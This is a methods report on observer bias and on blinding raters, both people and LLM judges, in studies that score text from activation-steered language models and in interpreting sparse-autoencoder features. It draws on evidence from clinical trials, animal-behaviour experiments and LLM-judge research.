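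The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their headline estimates suggest. The lower end of the MetaBLIND interval is 0.86, the same as the within-trial estimate of Pitre and colleagues. An average exaggeration of about 14% is just consistent with both, but one of 36% is not. The medical evidence seems to fit best with an average bias that is modest but large in some trials.

In cancer trials, the bias from knowing the treatment appears to be small. Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, compared local investigators, who knew which drug each patient was taking, with central reviewers of the same patients. The local investigators overstated the benefit by about 5% (a ratio of 0.95, from 0.91 to 0.98) for the time until a cancer grew or the patient died. There was no difference for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Doctors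 judge both outcomes by published criteria, so a detailed rubric may have kept the bias down. The comparison is imperfect because it is unclear for 37% of the reports whether the central reviewers were blind, and barely half of the trials that used both kinds of reviewer for tumour shrinkage published results from both.

Researchers who rate text can use the strong design without most of its defects, because two raters can receive exactly the same words. This is nearly impossible in medicine, because a patient examined twice is never in quite the same state. Video recordings, the usual material in experiments on animal behaviour, come closer to text in this respect.

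### Animals on video

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) ran three tests in a class of veterinary students, including the one with the pig videos described earlier. In the other two, they used the same method and had the students score cattle for panting and hens for their apparent emotions. The students scored the cattle as panting harder when they believed the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens they believed came from an organic farm.

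All three tests showed a bias in the expected direction. In the hen test, the size of the bias was related to each student's opinion of welfare on organic and conventional farms. So $b$ depends on the rater as well as the label. If this carries over to text, a rater who trusts the name "flattery feature" will shift more than one who has seen many misnamed features, and a researcher can't assume that a $b$ measured on one group of raters holds for another.

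Tuyttens and colleagues caution that students may not represent working scientists. The same caution applies to *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024), which also tested whether prior expectations shift students' estimates. The evidence on working scientists is mostly indirect and comes from comparing published papers.

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, paired evolutionary biology papers that reported similar experiments, one done blind and one not. They extracted the results without knowing which papers were blind. The non-blind study had the larger effect in 53 of the 83 usable pairs, compared with about 41 or 42 expected by chance. On average, the non-blind effects were larger by 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.025 to 0.55), or about 27%.

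That is close to the 0.23 from medicine, but the 27% covers more, because a biologist who isn't blind can also treat the animals differently, drop an outlier or stop collecting data once the result is significant. The two studies in a pair were separate experiments, so they may differ in other ways too. For example, the non-blind ones tended to be smaller, with an average sample of 39 against 66.

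Holman and colleagues also searched thousands of papers across the life sciences by computer. Among exact p-values from 7,644 papers, they found no clear difference between blind and non-blind work. Among 12,710 papers, the non-blind ones had a higher proportion of significant results. They put the difference at 0.12, or 1.2 extra significant results per paper, but they seem to have misread their own model. Coefficients in this kind of regression are normally in log-odds, in which case 0.12 corresponds to only two or three percentage points.

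Some reported figures are much larger. Kardish and colleagues (2015) cite a finding that people rated insect damage to woody plants nearly 500% higher with unblinded methods than with blinded ones. Scoring alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the methods may also have differed in which leaves the researchers picked. *Reporting animal research* (2020), the commentary on a widely used set of guidelines, mentions inflation of as much as 30% to 45% in animal experiments that lack safeguards such as randomisation and blinding. That range reflects several missing safeguards together, and the commentary describes direct evidence about blinding in animal research as limited.

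*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) reports that in several psychological studies, two-thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Careless errors alone should favour it only about half the time. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar add that bias is more likely when the variable lacks a clear definition, when the subject is hard to perceive, when scoring takes subjective judgement and when the observer has an interest in the outcome. A reply on a screen is easy to perceive, but the other three conditions often hold when researchers rate flattery, particularly if the people who built the feature also score the text.

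The earlier studies of flatfish reflexes and of medical teachers, neither of which found an overall shift, count on the other side.

### Labels on text

Experiments with LLM judges are closer still to this report's subject, because the judges rate text and a fresh copy of a judge has no memory of having scored it before. Several experiments in 2026 kept the text the same and changed only the information shown with it. Their results are easier to compare as percentages of the scoring range.

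On that measure, labeling a text as the judge's own work raised scores by 7% in Chae and colleagues' experiment. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, a low "prior score" lowered scores by 7% to 8% for most kinds of text and by about 1% in code review. The two larger figures are similar partly by chance, because the labels have little in common. Both are far smaller than the whole scale but too large to ignore.

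The measured bias also depends on the choice of judge. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings hardly changed when Popov's filenames named a rival's model, so an experiment that used only that judge would have missed the bias that the other two showed.

Small shifts also matter more when a judge has to choose between two texts than when the judge scores one. A change of 0.3 points makes little difference to a score of 2, but it can reverse the verdict between two nearly equal texts. This may be why the invented years in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues overturned many verdicts.

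Only one of these tests resembles a dose-response experiment. Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the prior score shown for a single summary, and GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in that score. An activation level is also a number that varies from item to item, but a judge has less clear reason to consider it. A prior score records how good somebody thought the text was, while an activation level is evidence of flattery only if the feature measures what its name claims.

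The labels in the animal experiments are more like activation levels than a filename or a year is, because they suggest a particular behavior. Hot weather suggests panting, just as "flattery feature: 6" suggests flattery. The best evidence about this kind of label therefore comes from people scoring animals, while the best evidence about LLM raters comes from LLM judges scoring text for other qualities.

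### How large the bias might be for activation levels

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters, whether people or LLM judges, to see or not see the activation level of the text they scored. Gao and colleagues hid the steering strength from all their annotators, which is the right way to run a study but means there are no unblinded scores to compare with the blind ones. The size of the bias in this setting therefore has to be inferred from research in medicine and animal behaviour, and from research on other kinds of label.

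The medical figure for scales gives one estimate. Suppose that half of a set of replies come from a steered model and half from an unsteered one, that the feature has nothing to do with flattery, and that raters who know the condition add $d$ standard deviations to the steered replies. The false correlation between condition and score is then

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}.$$

For $d = 0.23$ this gives a correlation of 0.11. The bias in the earlier worked example, which produced a false correlation of 0.31, was nearly three times as strong as the medical average, but not absurd, since the most extreme of the 16 trials, at 1.10 standard deviations, would give 0.48.

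Whether a correlation of 0.11 misleads anyone depends on the number of replies. With 180 replies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.26, and most researchers would report no effect. With 1,000 replies, it runs from about 0.05 to 0.17, and they would report a small but significant effect. Because LLM judges make it easy to collect a thousand ratings, a bias that would be hard to detect in a study with human raters can be reported as a finding.

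In the twelve replies, the mean flattery score rises by 4.3 points between level 0 and level 6, and scores within a level have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The table converts the same borrowed estimates into points to show how much of that rise each would explain if raters had known the levels.

| Borrowed estimate | Points added between levels 0 and 6 | Share of the 4.3-point rise |
|---|---|---|
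| Medical assessors: 0.23 standard deviations | 0.35 | 8% |
| Chae and colleagues' authorship label: 7% of the scale | 0.7 | 17% |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues' prior score: 0.27 points per point shown | 1.6 | 37% |

The last row is the least reliable because it comes from one judge and one summary, and it treats a unit of activation as if it were a point on the rating scale.

Most of the 4.3-point rise would remain after subtracting any one of the three biases. But the replies are invented and the rise is steep. If a real study found a rise of one point, the same biases would account for 35%, 70% or more than all of it. Ratings from people who knew the levels are therefore probably reliable for strong effects but not for weak ones, which most need careful measurement.

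The bias could be larger than these averages suggest, because a feature's label names the trait that the rater is scoring, and researchers often rate text from features they discovered themselves. It could also be smaller, because raw activation levels come in unfamiliar units that a rater may simply ignore. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely, and the answer may differ between a person and an LLM judge, or between two LLM judges.

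## Hiding the steering strength when rating generated text

Hiding the steering strength from raters takes little work. The experimenter chooses the strength and records it in a table, so replies aren't labeled with it unless someone adds a label. Most of the effort goes into hiding less obvious clues that could reveal the strength, such as filenames or the order of the rows.

### The procedure

The steps below use the flattery example, with replies generated at strengths of 0, 2, 4 and 6.

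1. Fix the rubric and the sample before generating any replies. Decide which prompts to use, how many replies each strength gets and what would justify dropping one. Otherwise the researcher can change the definition of flattery, or the sample, after seeing which version gives the steeper slope. In *Everything but the Software* (2026), the LLM judge received no run identifiers, treatment notes or usage logs, but the scoring guidance changed after the first AI scores came in. Hiding conditions from a judge can't protect against that.

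2. Generate every condition before anyone scores a reply. Include strength 0, which shows how much the model flatters without steering, and an equally hard push along a random direction. Without the random direction, extra flattery at strength 6 might come from disturbing the model at all and have nothing to do with the flattery feature. Finishing the text first also stops the researcher from generating a few more replies at whichever strength has disappointed them. In *SGHA* (2026), which tests systems that propose research problems, the judges start work only once all the candidate outputs are frozen.

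3. Strip the metadata. The rater's copy should contain the question, the reply and an identifier. The strength has to go, and so does anything that varies with it, such as the time of generation if the researcher ran the strengths one after another. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares models on scientific tasks, even hides the cost per token from its judges, because the price identifies the vendor.

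4. Assign identifiers that carry no meaning. A name like "s6_poem_03" gives the strength away at once. Numbering the replies in the order of generation does so more slowly, since a rater who notices that the last three all gush has learned something about the next batch. Codes for whole groups are also risky. Born points out that a rater who knows only that certain samples belong together may give them similar scores, without knowing which treatment they received.

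5. Shuffle the replies separately for each rater. If all the strength-6 replies come last, a rater's tiredness or drifting standards will look like an effect of steering. A single shuffle shared by all raters breaks up the blocks but gives everyone the same neighbours. If R04, a mild reply, always follows the gushing R09, it will seem restrained to every rater, and averaging won't remove the error. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore randomises the order independently for each judge.

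6. Store the key file where the raters can't open it. This prevents accidental glimpses, and it removes the temptation to look up a puzzling reply. Born recommends that a trusted colleague from outside the experiment create the key and keep it. A researcher working alone has only self-discipline, as in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents whose single author scored 718 rows under random codes before opening the key.

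7. Collect all the scores and freeze them. Freezing means saving a read-only copy and recording its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. This prevents the selective rechecking that raised the correlation in the twelve replies from 0.78 to 0.86. In *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026), which scores companies' prospects from old information, the researchers froze and hashed the score files before joining them to what later happened. A hash shows that the scores didn't change afterwards. It can't show that nobody looked at the answers beforehand.

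8. Send large disagreements to an adjudicator who is also blind, using a threshold set in advance. Disputed replies are the ones for which several scores are defensible, so an adjudicator who knew the strengths would have the most influence exactly where bias has the most room.

9. Only then join the key to the scores, by identifier, and check that every identifier matches once. Joining by row position is dangerous because one sorted column can attach every score to the wrong strength. The analyst can stay blind a little longer. Born has the colleague hand over neutral group numbers first and reveal their meaning after the analysis. With four strengths, codes such as K, P, T and W would let the analyst look for missing scores and apply the exclusion rules without knowing which replies ought to score highest. The slope has to wait, because it requires the real strengths.

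Gaps in the first round of scoring can lead to unblinded scoring later. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the first round covered only behaviours that a program had provisionally flagged, so it could not find any that the program had missed. The author looked for those only after the blinding key had been opened. Scoring more unflagged messages in the first round, and asking every question about each one, would have avoided most of the unblinded scoring.

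### Two annotators and 180 responses

Gao and colleagues followed most of this procedure, and their appendix gives details that many reports omit. For each of three behaviours, they drew ten questions at random from those that both models had answered. With two models and three strengths, this gave 180 responses.

The two outside annotators marked the passage that supported each score, which makes it harder to score on a hunch. The researchers joined the returned forms by identifier alone, then confirmed that the behaviour, rubric, question and response agreed for all 180 rows. This check takes a few minutes and catches the error of sorting one column separately from the others.

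Five annotators each scored 30 steered outputs. Their scores correlated at 0.93 and were within one point of each other on 82% of the outputs. This agreement is unusually high for steered text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.57 between raters in AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark.

Some of the difference probably comes from the scales and the texts being rated. AxBench uses a scale with three values, and all the texts in its check came from steered models. Gao and colleagues used an eleven-point scale and mixed responses steered in opposite directions, which are easier to tell apart. A correlation rises when the items differ more, even if the raters are no more careful.

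Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared human scores with those of their LLM judges. The ordinary correlation is 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.88 for refusal, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the responses, is 0.76 for sycophancy and 0.65 for refusal. The judges and humans agree on which responses are extreme, but agree less on the order of those in between. This matters in a study with several steering strengths, because researchers need the intermediate responses to determine whether flattery rises steadily or jumps at the highest strengths.

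One of the paper's authors scored the 17 disputed responses. Those scores replaced the annotators' scores, and the remaining responses received the average of the two annotators' scores. An author may hope for a particular result, but without seeing the steering strengths, the adjudicator had no obvious way to favor it. Any bias would also have had a limited effect, because the human scores serve only to check the LLM judges. The estimates of steering's effects come from three LLM judges that scored all 918 responses. Each judge received the question, the response and the rubric, and Gao and colleagues used the median of the three scores.

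By that measure, steering raised sycophancy by 1.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.75) and hallucination by 1.60, and did not clearly change refusal. The human scores mostly support this. They moved in the same direction as the LLM scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model, behaviour and non-zero strength.

Gao and colleagues used the procedure's random-direction control in the multiple-choice part of their study, but not for the open-ended responses. The human scores therefore can't show directly how sycophantic the models become when steered equally hard in a random direction. The strength of −2 partly makes up for this, because if any strong push made the models more sycophantic, the scores should rise at −2 as well as at +2.

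### Owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) asked people and models to do two blind tasks, one on text from unsteered models and one on steered text. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls. They then had it write sequences of numbers, trained a fresh copy on those numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations to see whether the preference survived. They measured the preference by asking each model to choose an animal and counting the replies that contained "owl", "owls" or "owlet".

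A reply can mention an owl without preferring one, so Vo and colleagues audited the count from their keyword screen. They took all 205 replies that the screen had flagged across 27 conditions, plus five unflagged replies from each condition, for a total of 340. The raters' file listed the replies in shuffled order, each with an identifier and its prompt. A separate key file recorded each reply's condition and generation, and whether the screen had flagged it.

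One annotator, who was not an author, agreed with the screen on all 340 replies. A panel of seven language models, none from the Qwen family, agreed by majority on 339. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that this question was almost as easy as spotting the word, so such high agreement is less surprising than it would be for flattery. Anyone can work out the screen's verdict by reading the reply, so the audit establishes what the raters were shown but not what they could infer.

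The audit also covers the fewest replies for the paper's most surprising result. At generation ten, owls disappeared from the replies when the researchers emptied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Only 15 audited replies came from that setting. None expressed an owl preference, but with so small a sample, up to about 20% of the replies in that setting could express one that the screen missed. The audit had only one human annotator, so agreement between people could not be measured.

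The second task is closer to the flattery example. Vo and colleagues steered an untreated copy of the model towards owls and asked whether the resulting text was still usable. Each completion received one of five labels: clean, mild, spam, broken or neither. In the first round, a rater labelled 434 completions without seeing the conditions, and recorded every label before anyone opened the key showing which condition each came from. An independent model then relabelled all 434. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91.

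The next round covered 960 completions from a different layer of the model. Five directions at three strengths, plus an unsteered baseline, gave 16 conditions with 60 completions each. One direction was random, and another was a decoy built by subtracting one set of dolphin prompts from another. These controls also tested the grader, GPT-5.5, which labelled all 60 unsteered completions "neither" and found no owl preference in the 180 decoy completions, so it wasn't reporting an owl preference regardless of the text.

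### A lost rubric and missing grades

Vo and colleagues disclose two faults in this grading. The first is that the exact wording of the rubric no longer exists. The five labels survive, but nobody can check how the rubric separated "clean" from "mild". The published rates of degraded text depend on that boundary because they count both "mild" and "spam" as degraded.

In the first round, a more lenient count that included only "spam" ranked the directions in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. The paper describes the second round as using the same rubric, but readers can't compare the instructions without the original wording. Saving the rubric in the same folder as the frozen scores would have prevented this.

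The second fault, missing grades, is harder to prevent. A second model was also supposed to grade the 960 completions, but it graded only 676. A simple rule for detecting broken text flagged 27.1% of the ungraded completions and 14.3% of the graded ones, so the missing grades were not randomly distributed.

These rates imply that the second grader skipped about 44% of the flagged completions and 26% of the others. The rule flags about 18% of the full set but a smaller share of the graded completions, so a researcher who used only the graded ones would underestimate the damage. Vo and colleagues rightly decline to report this grader's rates. On the 676 completions that both models graded, kappa was 0.82 and both models ranked the directions in the same order, but this is weak evidence about the other 284.

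Blinding can't prevent missing scores that the text itself causes. Suppose a rater finds R09, the most flattering of the twelve replies, too garbled to score. The mean at strength 6 falls from 6.7 to 6.0, although the rater never knew the strength. The rubric should therefore include a code for text that can't be scored, and the researcher should count how often raters used it at each strength after the strengths are revealed.

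Discarding bad text on purpose has the same effect. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a blinded LLM judge compared ways of steering the sentiment of film reviews, removing invalid outputs before scoring the rest. The reported scores cover only the 160 of 300 combinations of prompt and random seed that had valid outputs under every method. The judge couldn't favour a method when discarding outputs, since it didn't know which method had produced them. But steering may work best on those 160 combinations, and the scores might be worse on the other 140. Readers can judge how serious this is if a paper reports how many outputs each method lost.

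### Blinding an LLM judge

In a fresh context, an LLM judge has no information about the experiment beyond the text the researcher sends in that call. This makes it easier to blind than a colleague who has heard about the experiment. But a researcher can easily reveal the steering strengths by carelessly asking for scores in the same chat used to plan the experiment or generate the replies.

The simplest safeguard is to score each reply in a separate call that contains the question, the reply and the rubric. In *BC Protocol* (2026), three models scored 40 samples on five qualities in 600 separate calls, each containing only the text and the rubric for one quality. Separate calls prevent the judge's score for one reply or quality from influencing its score for the next.

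In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), researchers steered a model towards creativity and mixed its responses with those from other conditions. Five LLM judges rated the responses in random order, seeing only the task and the response. The researchers also removed a line from an earlier scoring prompt that had allowed the judge to be generous, and told the five judges to score the quality of the ideas regardless of length.

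Length still accounted for between 13% and 43% of the variation in scores, depending on the judge. If steering makes replies longer and the judge likes long replies, even a perfectly blind judge will favor steered replies. In the earlier model's terms, the steering level now affects the score through the text, as it should, but through the text's length instead of the property the judge is meant to rate. Blinding has no effect on this error, and only a better rubric or an adjustment for length can reduce it.

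Some judges can also open files. The judges in *K-Bench* examined an average of four output files per assessment, so blinding had to cover the folders as well as the prompt. The researchers replaced directory names with meaningless codes and redacted model and vendor names throughout the text. They also locked the files and compared hashes from before and after judging to check that the judges hadn't changed them. In a steering study, a judge with access to the project folder could read the file that matches each output to its steering strength.

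### Three answers side by side

A judge can also compare several replies at once. *SAEScientist-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents can find a feature for a given concept, has GPT-4o compare three answers to the same question. One comes from the unsteered model, one from the model steered with the chosen feature, and one from the model steered equally strongly in a random direction. The judge sees them as A, B and C in shuffled order. It rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept, and separately rates whether the answer still does what the user asked and whether the text has broken down.

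If $M$ is the mean concept rating over 20 questions and two rounds of judging, the steering score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{M_{\text{steered}} - \max(M_{\text{unsteered}}, M_{\text{random}})}{4}\right).$$

If the steered answers average 3.0, the unsteered ones 0.2 and the random-direction ones 0.6, the score is 60. Comparing the steered answers only with the unsteered ones would give 70, but the extra ten points would credit the feature with an effect that steering in a random direction also produces. Features chosen by experts score 57.75 on average, while the best AI agent scores 31.47.

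The researchers reshuffle the answers for the second round to reduce the effect of a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Two independent shuffles of three answers still produce the same order one time in six. Three rounds, with each answer appearing once in each position, would balance the positions exactly. The labels must also change from question to question, or a rater could learn that B is always the strange answer. For this reason, *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) varies the label mapping by topic when human experts rank anonymous manuscripts labelled A, B and C.

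*SAEScientist-Bench* also chooses the steering strength without using the judge. For each feature that an agent submits, the program tries several strengths on five questions that are separate from the final ones. It discards the strengths that produce broken text and picks the remaining one that most often produces words associated with the concept. If the program used the judge's ratings on the final questions to choose the strength, it would favour strengths that got high ratings by chance, and the score would be too high.

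Side-by-side comparison cancels some of the effect of the judge's mood, since a harsh judge is harsh to all three answers, but it also makes the steered answer easier to spot. An answer about household budgeting that keeps returning to cats looks odd anywhere, but it is unmistakable next to two ordinary answers. Broken text reveals the steering in the same way.

Side-by-side presentation suits a test of whether steering works, but separate calls are better for a dose-response study. If a judge saw the same question answered at strengths 0, 2, 4 and 6 together, it might rank the four answers and spread its scores evenly between them, which would make a small effect look like a steady increase. *SAEScientist-Bench* doesn't have this problem because its final test uses only one strength per feature.

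### Knowing the concept but not the strength

A rater has to know that flattery is the topic to score it, so naming the concept doesn't break blinding as long as nothing tells the rater which replies should show more of it. The judge's prompt in *SAEScientist-Bench* names the concept and lists what counts as evidence. For cats, purring, whiskers and litter boxes count, but words like "elegant" and "mysterious" are not enough. A list like this leaves less room for a judge's bias toward finding the concept.

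The same prompt begins with a statement that the judge is evaluating activation steering for one feature. This encourages the judge to look for an answer that has been tampered with. The statement could be deleted without loss, because no part of the rubric depends on it.

Raters learn less about the direction of the steering when a rubric names both ends of a scale instead of one. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people read 100 responses from a model that researchers had prompted to show one of two opposite traits. For each response, they saw the scenario and both trait words, and chose one trait, the other or "hard to say". They didn't know which trait the model had been told to show or how an LLM judge had scored the response. They saw a clear trait in 79% of the responses. A rubric for the poem could run from "harsher than the poem deserves" to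 "more flattering than it deserves", so that the rater couldn't tell which way the steering was meant to push.

Adding unsteered text that strongly shows the behaviour also helps. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a check in which 15 people rated analogies without knowing whether a text came from a steered model, a model asked for analogies, or a model that wrote literally. The requested analogies scored highest, at 3.80, followed by the steered ones at 3.16 and the literal text at 1.32. Raters of such a mixture cannot treat a good analogy as a sign of steering. Including a few replies from a model told to flatter the poet would have the same effect among the twelve.

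Raters occasionally need to know part of the condition. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models short animations of moving triangles and asked for descriptions. LLM judges then scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles and whether this was appropriate. A judge can't assess appropriateness without knowing what happened in the animation, so the judges received the type of animation and its script, but not the name of the model that wrote the description.

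An earlier version of the prompt also included the average human score for each clip. Zhang and colleagues removed it when they realised that it made their comparison between models and humans partly circular. Unlike the script, which is part of the task, the human average is part of the answer. A rater judging flattery needs to see the poem, because extravagant praise of a magnificent poem may be fair, but never needs to know the steering strength.

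### When the level is read from the model

Blinding is simpler when the researcher measures the activation level instead of setting it, because one program can record the activations while a rater scores the text elsewhere. The researcher joins the two files only at the end, using the identifiers. A widely used way to measure the level comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. As Vo and colleagues describe it, Chen and colleagues prompted a model to write some responses that show the trait and some that don't, filtered them with a judge, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other.

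*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses directions of this kind for sycophancy and two other traits. It takes one reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and another averaged over the whole response. The prompt reading can't depend on the response, so if it correlates with a blind score of the response, it has predicted the behaviour. The averaged reading is partly a measurement of the text itself, and may reflect the same gushing words that the rater responds to.

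Scoring the text before measuring the activation levels gives the strongest protection, because the rater can't know levels that haven't been measured yet. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), an LLM judge scored responses from 0 to 100 for each of 240 traits before the researchers collected the activations.

A judge's scores can influence the activation levels even if the judge never sees those levels. If a researcher builds a direction from responses that a judge labeled sycophantic, the direction may pick up the judge's quirks. For example, if the judge treats exclamation marks as flattery, the direction would respond to exclamation marks too, and its activation levels would agree with the same judge's blind scores on new text for that reason. A different judge, or preferably human raters, should score the test text.

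The person who computes the levels needs blinding too. They must choose a layer and whether to use the last token, the average or the maximum, and if they can see the scores, they may choose the combination with the highest correlation. Fixing these choices in advance prevents this, and showing that they make no difference rules it out as an explanation. Vo and colleagues measured the level of their owl direction mainly at layer 24, which they had chosen from an earlier analysis and not preregistered. They then repeated the measurement at all 28 layers. In the models that had inherited the owl preference, the level was higher than in the untreated model for every prompt at every layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the result.

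They took these readings at the last token of the prompt and ran the keyword screen separately on the replies to the same prompts. At generation ten, with an empty system prompt, the level remained positive for all 20 prompts in each of the three chains of models, but none of the 180 replies mentioned an owl. A rater who knew about the positive readings might have seen a trace of the owl in a reply that praised another nocturnal hunter. The keyword screen could not make that connection, so the gap between the positive readings and the lack of owls in the replies is believable.

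## Hiding the activation level when rating what a feature responds to

Before researchers can test whether a flattery feature makes a model flatter people, they need a reason to call it a flattery feature. They usually run a large amount of ordinary text through the model without steering it, collect passages on which the feature fired (had an activation level above zero), and ask a rater how well those passages fit one concept. Researchers often want to know whether passages with strong activations fit the concept better than those with weak ones. A rater who knows which activations were strong may rate those passages higher whether or not they fit better.

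### Which words fired, and how strongly

A rater who can't see the activation level still needs to know where in the passage the feature fired. For example, the invented passage "Your judgement is flawless, said the courtier, and the king sent him to count the sheep" fits a flattery feature if the feature fired on "flawless", but not if it fired on "sheep". Most passages touch on several concepts, so a rater who didn't know where the feature fired could find support for many different labels.

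The rater doesn't need to know how strongly the feature fired. Suppose a feature thought to respond to flattery fires on "stunning" in "the hotel has stunning views of the bay". A rater may decide that lavish praise is close enough to flattery if they know this was one of the strongest activations, but dismiss the passage as an advertisement if they know the activation was barely above zero. Both readings are defensible, so knowing the level can easily determine which one the rater chooses.

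| Information about the activation | What the rater needs it for | How it can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Which words the feature fired on | Finding the part of the passage to judge | Little, if every passage is marked in the same way |
| The level, as a number or a shade of highlighting | Nothing | A borderline passage looks better when the level is high |
| Which part of the feature's range the passage comes from | Nothing | The same, for a whole group of passages at once |
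| Other passages on which the feature fired | Working out an interpretation, if nobody has supplied one | The interpretation may fit these passages better than new ones |

Marking a word also reveals that the feature activated. If a study includes passages where the feature did not activate, the researchers have to mark a word in those too. Even then, the cropping and marking can give raters clues about the activation level.

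### 412 activation intervals

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a tiny one-layer language model and obtained 4,096 features from its 512 neurons. They wanted to know whether the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. One neuron, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

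Earlier work focused on the passages that activate a neuron most. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness, because many neurons appear to represent one concept at high activations but turn out to respond to a mix of concepts at lower ones. They therefore divided the activation range of each feature and neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them.

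A single annotator, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half for each. Bricken and colleagues describe him as blinded. He also co-wrote the paper, created the rubric with Nick Turner, and was one of the three people who did most of the drafting. The rubric also covers which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to write next.

| Step in the rubric | Points |
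|---|---|
| Form an interpretation from the activations in all intervals and from the promoted tokens | none |
| Rate your confidence in it | 0–3 |
| Rate how well the bolded, high-activation tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, check whether the feature promotes them clearly less than the others | 0–1 |
| Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

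The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the single point is available only when some promoted tokens don't fit. The median feature interval scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. A 0 meant the annotator could not form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Most of the score therefore depends on whether the annotator finds an interpretation. An annotator who gives up awards nothing, while one who looks a little longer and finds a vague interpretation might award five or six points. Someone who expected neurons to be meaningless could lower their scores just by giving up on them sooner. Hiding which items were neurons guards against this, and is presumably what "blinded" means here, since the study compared neurons with features. Jermyn may still have guessed which items were neurons, because he would have expected a neuron to respond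 to unrelated passages. But giving up sooner is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points by itself, and two automated tests in the same paper, with Claude in place of the annotator, also favoured the features.

### What the annotator knew about the intervals

Bricken and colleagues also report that higher activation intervals fitted the interpretations better than lower ones. They suggest that the features may point in slightly wrong directions, which could make them behave inconsistently at low activation levels. Hiding which items are neurons does not protect this finding from rater bias. The annotator would have to score each interval without knowing its activation level, and neither the description of the scoring nor the rubric specifies whether the interval labels were hidden.

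It is hard to see how the rater could have stayed blind to the activation levels under this rubric. He had to form an interpretation from activations across all intervals, so he must have looked at passages from the whole range before scoring any of them. If the passages were grouped and labelled by interval, he knew roughly how strong each activation was, but he could have scored them blind if they were shuffled and unlabelled.

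Knowing the activation levels can affect how an annotator interprets a feature as well as how they score it. Suppose the passages that activate a flattery feature most strongly are all extravagant compliments, while the weakest include thank-you notes, wedding toasts and hotel advertisements. An annotator who knows which passages are strongest will probably call the feature "flattery", and the weak passages will fit that label badly. An annotator who sees the same passages unsorted might settle on "warm words", which fits them all about equally well. Only the first annotator would find that fit improves with activation level, even if both scored every passage fairly against their own label.

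The finding also depends on a small part of the rubric, one annotator's rating of the bolded tokens on a scale from 0 to 5. The other ratings, for confidence, promoted tokens and specificity, concern the feature as a whole, so they should not have changed between intervals if the annotator applied the rubric consistently.

There is better evidence for the pattern in a few features that Bricken and colleagues could check without a rater. For a feature that responds to Hebrew, they had a program compute

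$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Hebrew})}{P(s)}$$

for each string $s$. This measures how much more likely the string is in Hebrew than in text generally. Hebrew letters have their own block of character codes, so the program needs no judgement to recognise them. The feature was highly specific to Hebrew in the upper part of its range and also responded weakly to other things, especially other languages with their own scripts. An annotator's expectations can't explain that. Flattery has no character codes, however, and for features like that the evidence still depends on a reader.

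### Claude without the interval labels

Bricken and colleagues describe the blinding of their automated test of activations in more detail. The test used two separate conversations with Claude 2. In the first, they showed Claude 49 examples for a feature, with each token's activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 9 and each example labeled with its interval. Ten examples came from the top interval, 24 came from lower ones, five were random text, and ten showed the feature's top tokens in different contexts. Claude then wrote a short explanation of what the feature responded to.

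In the second conversation, Claude received the explanation and up to 60 new examples, and predicted the activation of every token. The researchers had shuffled the examples, removed the interval labels and the promoted tokens, and left blanks for the predictions. Half of the examples came from the activation intervals. The rest were random text or showed the top tokens out of context, so Claude couldn't assume that the feature had fired. Each example had nine tokens, giving up to 540 predictions per feature, which the researchers compared with the true activations by rank correlation.

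Claude knew the activation levels when it named the feature, but not when it took the test, which used different examples. This is better than the manual scoring, in which one person formed the interpretation and then scored passages from the same range against it. Whoever names a feature has good reason to look at the levels, because the name should account for what separates strong responses from weak ones, but there is no such reason to look at them when testing the name.

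Only the explanation was meant to pass from the first conversation to the second. But for 13% of features, Claude left out the tags around its final answer, so the second conversation received its full reasoning, which could include specific words on which the feature fired. The same error occurred for 19% of neurons, and the scores in these cases were not significantly different, so it doesn't explain why features did better.

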